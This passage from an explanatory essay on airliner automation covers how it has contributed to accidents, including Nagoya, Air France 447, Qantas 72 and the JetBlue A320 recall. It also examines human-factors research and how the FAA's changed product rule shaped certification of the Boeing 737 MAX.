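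Airbus denied that a design fault had caused the crash, and many other airliners had similar interlocks. The excess speed, the wind and the standing water all contributed. But the designers had to balance the risk of treating a flying aircraft as landed against the risk of treating a landed aircraft as flying, and they had guarded much more strongly against the first. As a result, the pilots lost their main means of stopping in unusual but foreseeable weather.

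### Nagoya

The Airbus A300-600R that crashed at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994 had conventional controls and no fly-by-wire envelope protection. The copilot of the China Airlines flight was landing by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its approach path. He pushed the control column forward to return to the path, and the crew then switched on the autopilot, apparently for help.

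The autopilot was still in go-around mode, which commanded a climb, and pushing the column did not disconnect it in that mode. As the copilot held the elevators nose-down, the autopilot gradually turned the whole tailplane nose-up. The two inputs offset each other for a while, which hid how far out of balance the aircraft had become. After the crew disconnected the autopilot, the tailplane stayed where it was, and when the engines went to high power the nose rose steeply. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died. Crews and autopilots had already made similar conflicting inputs on related Airbus models without causing a crash.

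Pilots confused by an autopilot traditionally switched it off. The Nagoya crew did the opposite, as did pilots in other incidents of the period. Designers who assumed that confused crews would disconnect the autopilot had not accounted for this.

### What researchers had predicted

Researchers had described the general problem before the A320 flew. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. The operator must then watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does. People are bad at watching because their attention fades when little happens, and they get worse at taking over because their skills decline without practice. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge drew on existing psychology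 and industrial control rooms, reported no new experiment, and did not predict which cockpit controls would cause trouble.

In 1986 and 1987 Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation for NASA, surveyed Boeing 757 pilots and asked whether the automation still surprised them. According to Sarter and Woods's summary, about 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft said it did, and about 20 per cent said they did not understand some features of the flight management system. These figures do not show what caused the surprises or how dangerous they were.

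To fill that gap, Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline, asking for detailed accounts of surprises. Of the 135 who replied (15 per cent), 45 per cent agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand. Because so few replied, pilots who had run into trouble may be over-represented. The accounts are more informative than that percentage. The most common concerned vertical navigation, the modes in which the flight management system controls climbs and descents. Another 28 described mode changes that the crew had not commanded. For example, if a pilot asked for too steep a climb, the system could switch modes by itself to protect the airspeed, and the rate of climb would change sharply.

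The two researchers also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews quickly mastered routine programming, but late in the course many still could not explain the system's behaviour. This suggested that pilots were learning recipes that worked only in ordinary situations.

### The simulator study

To test this, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300 and six were finishing their training. The researchers built the trip around situations that earlier pilots had found difficult and questioned the pilots during quiet periods.

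Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Before take-off, the researchers asked them how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot must disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step. One of the four who included it said he did so only because he thought it was standard procedure.

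The pilots also had to explain how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly ordered them to turn away from other traffic. Only three pilots knew all three ways to do this, and 14 suggested at least one that would not have worked. When the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, the guidance symbols disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

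The study shows that experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge that normal flying did not expose. Some were surprised by these gaps, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." If that was typical, surveys that rely on pilots' own ratings of how well they understand their aircraft will understate the problem. The study cannot show that automation made pilots less safe overall, because it had no comparison group flying an older cockpit. The pilots were also a small group of volunteers in a training device, and they described the abandoned take-off rather than performing it.

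Sarter and Woods attributed the confusion to pilots' incomplete mental models of the automation and to displays that gave them too little feedback to correct those models. They argued that better training would help, but that designers should also make it easier to see what the automation was doing and what it would do next.

### The FAA's 1996 report

After Nagoya, the FAA commissioned a team of regulators, test pilots and researchers to study the automated airliners of Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) found that these aircraft generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. But people in the industry had concerns about mode awareness on every type, including those that had not crashed, and the team concluded that the weaknesses were not limited to one manufacturer.

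Part of the trouble was that the same function had different names on different aircraft, and similar-looking knobs did different things. The team criticised controls with several functions and noted that some people blamed look-alike displays for Strasbourg and several similar incidents. There were also too many modes. Manufacturers kept them all because each had at least one customer who wanted it, though no airline that commented used every one. The A320 has motionless thrust levers and unlinked sidesticks, which do not let one pilot feel what the other is doing. The team found too little evidence to say whether the cues that replaced lever and stick movement were good enough.

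Certification rules had not kept up with automation. They treated workload as the main human factor, and an aircraft could meet the workload standard even if its automation misled the crew. The team recommended that regulators examine every new flight deck for features likely to cause errors, and that investigators ask why a pilot had erred instead of stopping at "pilot error". The team made 51 recommendations in all, according to Hansard (1997).

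The report also helps explain why earlier warnings had so little effect. Team members repeatedly heard that a feature must be safe because it had not yet caused an accident. Airlines could easily calculate the cost of a modification but not the number of crashes it would prevent, so they seldom paid for one until an accident forced them to. Pilots avoided confusing modes, which kept the number of serious incidents down and made the weakness harder to see.

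The most detailed research also came too late for the A320's designers. Aerospatiale was running an A320 development simulator in 1984, a year after Bainbridge's paper and two years before Wiener's first survey. Sarter and Woods published their detailed findings only after the Bangalore and Strasbourg crashes. A designer who had read Bainbridge in 1983 would have known to worry about the crew's role, but not that "-33" and "-3.3" were dangerously alike. Trials with ordinary line pilots might have revealed this, but the rules did not require them.

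Change remained slow after 1996. Victor Riley, of the avionics maker Honeywell, had called for "revolutionary, rather than evolutionary" improvement in cockpits, but FlightGlobal thought this was unlikely to come soon. Redesigning and recertifying a flight management system was expensive, and pilots had already learned the old one. The FAA adopted a general design rule on managing crew error only in 2013, several years after Europe did.

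## Failures that appeared decades into fly-by-wire service, 2005 to 2025

The A320 crashes at Habsheim, Bangalore, Strasbourg and Warsaw happened within six years of the type's first passenger flight. Other failures in fly-by-wire airliners took much longer to appear. Air France lost an Airbus A330 in 2009, when the type had been in service for 15 years. In 2025 an A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots, 37 years after the first A320 entered service.

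### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic just under four hours later, killing all 228 people aboard. Searchers did not find the wreck, 3,900 metres down, until April 2011. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

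Airliners measure their speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. The faster the aircraft flies, the more the pressure in the tube exceeds the static pressure, that of the undisturbed air outside. At a Mach number *M*, the ratio of the two pressures is:

(1 + 0.2*M*²)^3.5

At Mach 0.8, the pressure in the pitot tube is about 52 per cent above static pressure. If ice crystals block the tube and that excess drops to 6 per cent, the instruments show Mach 0.3. In BEA's worked example of such a blockage at 35,000 feet, the indicated airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97 and the altimeter reads about 300 feet low, although the aircraft has neither slowed nor descended.

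The A330 has three pitot probes, and its flight-control computers normally use the middle reading. This protects against one bad probe, but not against weather that blocks all of them. The probes on flight 447 exceeded the requirements of the certification standard, but the standard did not reflect the ice-crystal conditions found at high altitude. BEA described the blockage as "known but misunderstood".

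The captain had gone to rest soon after 2:00 Universal Time, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The less experienced copilot was flying from the right-hand seat.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected as the speed readings fell, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, which has no stall protection. The pilot took control and raised the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot announced that they had lost the speeds. The nose was on its way to 11 degrees up. |
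| 2:10:36 | The left-hand display showed a valid speed again, about 50 knots lower than before. The aircraft was near 37,000 feet and still climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot selected full thrust and kept the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then began to fall. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returned. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. |
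| About 2:12:17 | The pilot lowered the nose, and the warning started again. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea with its nose 16 degrees up. |

The engines worked normally and the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs. BEA's simulation showed that if the pilot had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually left but stayed close to its cruising altitude.

The climb used up speed the aircraft needed. If thrust only balances drag, ½*v*² + *gh* stays constant, where *v* is the true airspeed, *h* the height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. An A330 at Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet has a true airspeed of about 460 knots, and climbing 3,000 feet would reduce it to about 380. Flight 447 began its climb with less thrust than it needed even for level flight, so it lost speed faster than this.

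As the aircraft slowed, the wing needed a larger angle of attack to support it. In cruise, the angle was only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggered the stall warning. In alternate law, the pilot could pull past the warning and into the stall. The automatic trim then moved the tailplane from 3 degrees nose-up to 13 degrees, where it stayed.

The stall warning stopped because of a precaution against false alarms. Angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so the computers treated their readings as invalid when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. The falling aircraft met the air at such a steep angle that the speed probes registered less than 60 knots. Lowering the nose made the angle-of-attack readings valid again and brought the warning back. At least twice, the pilot appears to have responded by pulling up again, which silenced it. BEA thought recovery was doubtful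 at best by then. The silence helps to explain the confusion in the last minutes, but not how the aircraft came to stall.

### Crew, training and cockpit design

The pilots had enough information in the first minute to keep the aircraft safe. Their pitch and roll displays were working, and the speed shown on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The second copilot noticed the climb and repeatedly told his colleague to descend. Neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which gives a pitch angle and a thrust setting to hold. They also did not mention the stall warning, although it sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

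Training had not prepared the pilots of flight 447 for the emergency they faced. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. They had never practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Their simulator exercise on lost airspeed had included no failure messages, but on flight 447 they received many in quick succession.

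The pilot flying may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said, "I have the impression we have speed", pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots' theory courses gave as much weight to the dangers of overspeed as to those of an ordinary stall, and linked buffeting to both. In an A330, buffeting occurs only near the stall.

The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the cockpit displays showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and not the cause. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared several times. Just before the long stall warning, it came back in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and neither pilot called out the change. BEA thought the pilot might have followed the bars, in which case mode confusion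 contributed to this crash too.

The BEA asked whether another crew would probably have done the same. In the 13 earlier losses of airspeed it studied, no crew had applied the procedure. Other crews had also dismissed brief stall warnings as false. But all 13 crews had kept the aircraft within its limits, and none had climbed into a stall. The pilots' inputs therefore explain much of the difference between this flight and the others, but weaknesses in training and displays had been present on many flights.

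The crash also cast doubt on the aircraft's safety assessment, which rated a total loss of airspeed as only "major", two categories below catastrophic. That rating assumed that pilots would steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. Pilots who failed to steady it were unlikely to manage the other two steps. EASA's test pilots later tried multiple probe blockages in a simulator and confirmed the rating, but they knew which failure to expect, so their results were a poor guide to how a surprised airline crew would react.

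French courts have disagreed about whether failings by Airbus and Air France caused the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. In April 2023 a lower court cleared both companies of involuntary manslaughter, finding some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Both have repeatedly denied the charges. The legal battle was expected to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

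The appeal court's wording is hard to reconcile with BEA's account, which includes the pilots' inputs in the chain of events. But BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame, while the court had to decide whether the companies were criminally liable.

### Upset-recovery training

Upset-recovery training teaches pilots to recover from stalls and extreme attitudes. In the summer of 2009, Air France added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed that included high-altitude flight in alternate law and approaches to the stall. The BEA recommended that EASA require regular stall practice at high altitude and add surprise to training scenarios.

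Regulators later made such training mandatory. A 2013 FAA rule, adopted largely in response to the Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in February 2009, required US airlines to train their pilots in full stalls from March 2019. The European Union made upset recovery part of airline pilots' initial training from December 2019.

Simulators limited what this training could teach. They reproduce an aircraft's behaviour from flight-test data, which rarely extend far into a stall. BEA could simulate flight 447 only until 2:10:54, three seconds after the continuous warning began, because its model was not valid beyond the tested range. To simulate a full stall, engineers must estimate part of the aircraft's behaviour. Instructors also find it hard to surprise pilots who arrive expecting something to fail.

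### Malaysia Airlines 124 and Qantas 72

On flight 447, the automation handed control to the pilots when its data became unreliable. In two earlier upsets near Western Australia, the computers acted on false data.

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up without a command, rose to about 41,000 feet and slowed until the stall warning sounded. The crew regained control and returned to Perth without injuries. Australian investigators traced the fault to a unit containing several accelerometers, which sense changes in motion. One had failed in 2001, and the unit had kept working without it, as designed. When a second failed in 2005, a software error let the unit use the first one's readings again. Because the backup sensors had kept the unit working, the software error stayed hidden until the second failure.

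Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send false values. These units supply the computers with speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. Two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011). At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened.

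The flight-control computers compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed too much from the other values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, so a single false spike did no harm. But the faulty unit sent many spikes, and the computers could accept one as real if it arrived 1.2 seconds after another, just as they returned to live data.

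Suppose the true angle was 2 degrees and the spike showed 50. The average would be 26 degrees, far beyond the stall angle, and the computers would push the nose down, as they should in a real stall. The third unit's correct reading would not help, because the computers left it out of the average.

The faulty unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The ATSB could not establish why. It considered software bugs, hardware faults and electromagnetic interference, and found each unlikely. It had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. Airlines had used this model for more than 128 million hours, with only three known cases of the fault. Two were in the same unit, in 2006 and 2008.

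The Qantas flight was the only known case of the weakness in the computers' filter causing a dive in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10^-8 per hour. The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous" rather than catastrophic because a worse outcome was very unlikely. The observed rate was within the limit for that class, 10^-7 per hour, but because it was based on a single event, the true rate could have been as high as 1.7 × 10^-7 at 95 per cent confidence, which is over the limit. If the effect had been classed as catastrophic, even the observed rate would have been about 36 times the limit.

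Airbus had developed the control system in 1991 and 1992. It missed the problem in its reviews, safety analysis, tests and simulations because it had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. After the accident, Airbus redesigned the filter.

### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down over the Gulf of Mexico. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary report on 29 January 2026. The NTSB's text, reposted in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), says the aircraft was at 35,000 feet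 in smooth air and clear weather, so turbulence is an unlikely cause.

JetBlue found the fault in one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and replaced that computer. On 28 November Airbus warned airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software standard L104. At worst, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the airframe. The same day, EASA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, though they could fly an aircraft for up to three flight cycles without passengers to reach a repair base.

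News reports said about 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half the worldwide A320 fleet. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* calls the result a "mass grounding", but most of the aircraft only needed to go back to an earlier software standard, which took a few hours.

A high-energy particle that strikes a computer chip may change a stored 0 to a 1 without damaging the chip, and the program then works with the wrong number. Space-weather specialists objected that solar activity on 30 October had been ordinary. This counts against a solar flare as the trigger, but not against a particle strike, because cosmic rays from beyond the solar system constantly produce such particles in the atmosphere. After the Qantas accident, the ATSB had identified these strikes as an ongoing risk to aircraft electronics. Airbus may therefore have found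 a real weakness in L104 even if the Sun had nothing to do with the JetBlue incident.

Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the ELAC computers. They allege that JetBlue knew of problems with the computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Their lawyers add that French experts blamed a switchover between ELACs and did not list solar radiation as a likely cause. This is weak evidence against radiation, because BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* is a brief notice based on preliminary information from the United States, and it describes the switchover only as likely. A particle strike could also have caused the switchover by disrupting one computer. The NTSB leaves the probable cause to its final report, so its preliminary report does not settle the dispute.

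### Why these failures took so long to appear

A rare failure may appear late simply because a new type takes years to accumulate flying hours. Suppose a failure occurs once in 28 million flight hours on average, and each aircraft flies 4,000 hours a year. The first case would take an average of 70 years to appear in a fleet of 100 aircraft, and seven years in a fleet of 1,000. The danger to each flight is the same throughout, so the first case does not mean the aircraft have become less safe. Qantas 72 fits this pattern, and so does Malaysia 124, which occurred only after two sensors had failed in the same unit.

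Rarity explains less about Air France 447, because other A330 and A340 crews had already lost their airspeed readings in cruise. In this case, pilots' skills may have changed. Both copilots had begun their airline careers on the A320, while the captain had flown older jets with conventional controls. BEA found that training did not make up for pilots' lack of experience on conventional aircraft or lack of hand flying at high altitude. An internal Air France review had also called some long-haul pilots' flying skills poor. If such skills decline as older pilots retire, the risk of a crash after an autopilot disconnects can rise even though the aircraft has not changed. But BEA did not measure pilots' skills over time, so its evidence cannot show whether the copilots had lost these skills or never learned them.

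A software update can introduce a new fault into an old aircraft. The JetBlue A320 dated from 2005, according to *NTSB Report* (2025), an unofficial copy of the agency's record. The suspect software, L104, was newer than the standard that replaced it in the recall. Airlines had flown A320s for 37 years by then, but only flights with L104 gave direct evidence of how it behaved. If the NTSB finds another cause, JetBlue 1230 will no longer be an example of such a fault, though the weakness Airbus reported in L104 still will be.

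## New technology approved as an update to an old design, 1967 to 2017

The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 in December 1967. In March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the same type certificate, although the MAX had different engines, cockpit displays and flight-control software. The changed product rule determined which parts of the MAX had to meet current safety standards and which could meet older ones.

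### The changed product rule

The FAA adopted the rule because manufacturers were launching fewer completely new designs and making more changes to approved ones, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). Until then, many changes did not have to meet the latest standards, and small changes had added up to large differences from the original aircraft.

The rule, section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, works together with section 21.19, which covers changes that need a new certificate. Applying the two sections means, in effect, answering four questions.

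| Question | Which rules apply |
|---|---|
| Is the change so extensive that nearly the whole design needs investigating again? | If so, the change is "substantial". The aircraft needs a new type certificate and must meet current rules throughout. |
| If not, is the change "significant"? | If so, the changed parts and the areas they affect must meet current rules. If not, they may use earlier ones. |
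| Does the change leave an area unaffected? | That area may keep its earlier rules. |
| Would meeting a current rule add little to safety, or be impractical? | The affected area may use an earlier version of that rule. |

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original approval no longer hold. The FAA must also consider earlier changes to the design. A change can affect areas well beyond the new part. The MAX's heavier engines, for example, required a stronger wing, fuselage and main landing gear.

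The FAA's guidance on the rule, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), includes examples of each kind of change, which the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), an advisory panel drawn mainly from industry, reviewed. Moving the wing from the bottom of the fuselage to the top is a substantial change, as is replacing an all-metal airframe with a composite one. Converting the flight controls to fly-by-wire is only a significant change, so a manufacturer could put the technology that defines Airbus's fourth generation of jets into an older design without a new certificate.

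### From the 737-100 to the MAX

Boeing updated the 737 with the Classic series in 1984 and the Next Generation, or NG, in 1997. Each series had new, quieter engines that used less fuel. Boeing based the MAX on an NG model, the 737-800, which the FAA had approved in March 1998, two years before it adopted the changed product rule.

In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and favoured a new small aircraft. But Airbus had just launched the A320neo, whose new engines were meant to cut fuel use by up to 15 per cent, and American Airlines was preparing to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. An industry analyst estimated that a new design would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. Boeing chose the new engines that summer. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification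 of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wing. This made the aircraft more likely to pitch up in some conditions, and Boeing added MCAS to counter this.

Boeing applied for an amended certificate in January 2012 and listed 12 significant changes. One of them, "system revisions", included MCAS, according to the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel of five experts appointed by the US transport secretary after the MAX crashes. In June, Boeing submitted a more detailed paper that listed 201 changes and mentioned MCAS briefly. The FAA agreed that the MAX did not need a new certificate.

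### The rules the MAX did not have to meet

After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had approved the MAX's flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the aircraft had to meet some rules from 1967, some from the date of Boeing's application and some from the years between. About 40 regulations had documented exceptions, including one on fasteners.

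The most important exception concerned crew alerting, meaning the lights, sounds and messages used to warn pilots of problems. The regulations behind the original 737 had no section on it. The version in force when Boeing applied for approval of the MAX was much more demanding. The MAX complied with five of its provisions and satisfied two more under conditions that the FAA and Boeing had agreed separately. The provisions it did not meet included requirements to alert pilots through at least two senses and to limit the effects of false alarms. Boeing's 757 and 767 had shown their alerts on a central display since the 1980s, but the 737 kept an older arrangement of separate lights and sounds.

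A related rule requires cockpit equipment, alone and in combination with other equipment, to be designed so that trained pilots can use it safely. The MAX's certification data sheet implied that the whole aircraft met this rule, but the FAA had applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as covered by the rule, so nobody assessed whether it complied.

Exceptions like these are not necessarily unsafe, because a new alerting system in an old cockpit can introduce faults of its own, and pilots who fly both versions may confuse the two. But the decision to grant one depends heavily on judgement. The review found that the rules did not clearly define key terms such as "substantial" and "affect", and that FAA officials disagreed about how to apply them.

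### One type rating for old and new

Airlines save money if their pilots can move to a new version of an aircraft after a short course. The House committee describes avoiding simulator training as one of the MAX programme's "premier principles". Boeing aimed for level B, the second lightest of the FAA's five levels of difference training. Pilots can complete level B training on a computer.

Boeing reportedly also had a contractual incentive to avoid simulator training for MAX pilots, because it would owe Southwest Airlines, a large 737 operator, $1 million per aircraft if they needed it. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the penalty would have been about 7 to 8 per cent of that.

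A common type rating gives a manufacturer a reason to make the new aircraft look and handle like the old one. This similarity benefits safety because pilots who fly both versions in the same week can rely on the same habits. However, the common rating also gives the manufacturer a reason to leave out improvements that pilots would have to learn, or to present a new function as a minor extension of an old one.

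The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that without MCAS, the MAX might have failed the FAA's requirements for handling at high speed, so protecting the type rating was not Boeing's main reason for adding it. But a new function that pilots had to understand could have put the training target at risk. During certification, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual. As a result, the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly assess it.

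Boeing and the FAA also had a technical argument for treating MCAS as minor. They expected a malfunction to look like a runaway stabiliser, in which the tailplane moves without a command. Pilots already trained for that emergency. The argument depended on crews recognising the problem quickly, an assumption that failed in both MAX crashes.

### Judging the changes piece by piece

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. The review found that the rule worked well for self-contained changes but did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes, the way systems interact or the demands on the crew.

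Boeing submitted each change and the areas it affected separately, showing that they complied with particular regulations. It also did several of its risk analyses mostly on individual changes and subsystems. The reviewers thought the rule called instead for treating a change as affecting the whole aircraft until the manufacturer showed otherwise.

The FAA's original rule asked manufacturers to show that the "changed product" met the standards, which could mean the whole aircraft. In 2012 the FAA published a clarification that encouraged a narrower reading. It explained in a follow-up notice of the same title (2013) that the rule's purpose was to evaluate a change and its effect on the product, without certifying the entire product again. This makes sense if the only concern is repeating old work, but it depends on someone correctly tracing every effect of the change.

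Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack sensors, and neither MCAS nor any other change affected how they worked. They therefore fell outside the scope of the examination, which was the "change and areas affected by the change". But MCAS relied on their readings, so a faulty sensor could now make the software push the nose down. The review recommended that manufacturers also examine areas *affecting* a change.

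MCAS also used the tailplane for a purpose that the regulations had not been written to cover. Pilots and autopilots normally move the tailplane to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the controls. MCAS moved it to change how heavy the control column felt. The review team thought this should have prompted an issue paper, the document in which the FAA and a manufacturer work through an unresolved certification question. It believed such a paper would probably have revealed that the tailplane could overpower the elevators.

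That is a judgement made with hindsight. FAA staff received information about MCAS, but in fragments sent to different groups, so it was hard for any of them to see its full significance. Nobody singled out MCAS for closer study of how crews would cope with it, and no such tests took place.

### The case for amended certificates

The *Official Report of the Special Committee*, published in January 2020, defended the use of amended certificates. The committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new type certificate would have brought closer scrutiny of the MAX or produced a safer aircraft, and the experts consistently said no. They thought the FAA would have spent time re-examining parts of the 737-800 that had not changed, while the changed parts would have gone through the same process either way.

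The committee also argued that amended certificates help safety improvements reach airlines sooner. A manufacturer can add new technology to an aircraft with a long service record, when it might otherwise have waited for a completely new design. The practice is common. By the committee's count, Airbus had amended the certificate for the A320 family 43 times, and it also used an amended certificate for the A320neo.

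Certifying an aircraft as a new design does not guarantee a better review than approving it as an update. Regulators grounded the Boeing 787, a new design, in January 2013 after two battery fires. US investigators found flawed assumptions in Boeing's safety assessment and inadequate oversight by the FAA. The House committee later found similar weaknesses in the MAX programme.

The experts' unanimous answer is still weaker evidence than it seems, because the Special Committee described its work as collaborative and not investigative, and its interviewees included the FAA and Boeing staff who had certified the MAX. A new certificate would have required the whole aircraft to meet the current crew-alerting rule, unless the FAA granted an exemption. It is much less certain that a new certificate would also have exposed the danger of MCAS, because a new design can go through the same piecemeal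 review.

The committee also described MCAS as an extension of Boeing's speed trim system, which had 200 million flight hours of safe operation on earlier 737s. Those hours were useful evidence about the old system but weak evidence about MCAS, which moved the tailplane in different circumstances and for a different purpose. Even if every hour had applied to MCAS, a record with no failures would have shown only that the failure rate was below 1.5 × 10^-8 per hour, at 95 per cent confidence, which is 15 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

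The Special Committee's recommendations were closer to those of the FAA's international reviewers than its defence of the process suggests. It wanted the FAA to examine how changes interact with the rest of the aircraft and its crew, and warned that old assumptions may not suit a system that has been adapted several times. The two groups mainly disagreed about the certificate. The international review wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements and needs to be replaced or given a new certificate.

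### Telling an update from a transition

An aircraft's past record remains useful after an update if its parts fail about as often as before and the failures have similar consequences. A small change can give a failure different consequences without changing how often it happens.

If a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours and the worst result is a "major" failure, that rate is within the limit used in system safety assessments. If new software can turn the same false reading into a crash, the rate is 10,000 times too high. The sensor's service record is still an accurate measure of how often it fails, but it doesn't reflect the greater danger of each failure.

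By this test, most of the MAX's changes were updates. A longer nose-gear strut or a reshaped tail cone does not change what pilots must do when something else breaks. MCAS was closer to a transition because it moved the tailplane in response to existing sensors and created an emergency that pilots had not practised in that form. A regulator could look for such cases by asking which unchanged parts the new function depends on, what happens when each one fails, and what the crew must then do. These questions would not catch an effect that nobody imagined, but MCAS's dependence on the sensors was visible in the design.

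### The rule in 2026

In 2020 Congress ordered a review of the changed product rule, but the basic test for a new certificate was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate*. The FAA's 2016 guidance was also still active.

The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee has proposed a more precise version of that test. A changed airliner would need a new certificate if it differed in at least three of these five respects:

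- its main configuration or overall construction
- the size or structure of its airframe, such as a fuselage more than 40 per cent longer
- its systems, if accumulated changes extensively affected the overall architecture or critical aspects of how the crew operates the aircraft
- the principle on which its engines work
- its thrust or maximum take-off weight, if either changed by more than 45 per cent

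This would make decisions more predictable, but it measures how much of the design has changed, not how novel the change is. A function like MCAS could meet at most one of the five conditions by itself. The same is true of a conversion to fly-by-wire, since the committee says that system changes alone should not require a new certificate.

The result would also depend on which earlier aircraft the FAA used for comparison. An international group of regulators wants to compare each new version with a fixed reference design, so that a manufacturer cannot stay below the threshold by making a series of small changes. The committee objects that this would discourage manufacturers from improving existing aircraft. The committee would let manufacturers add a newer reference design once they had shown that a later version broadly met current safety goals.

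Other proposals deal more directly with what went wrong on the MAX. In July 2026 the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommended that manufacturers keep reassessing which areas a change affects as the design develops, and that they widen the affected area for rules that apply across much of the aircraft. The committee also asked the FAA to define "impractical" more clearly and to set up a process for public comment on exceptions granted for that reason.

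## MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes, 2018 to 2020

The Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 aboard. Both aircraft were less than five months old. In each case, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down.

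### Why larger engines led to new software

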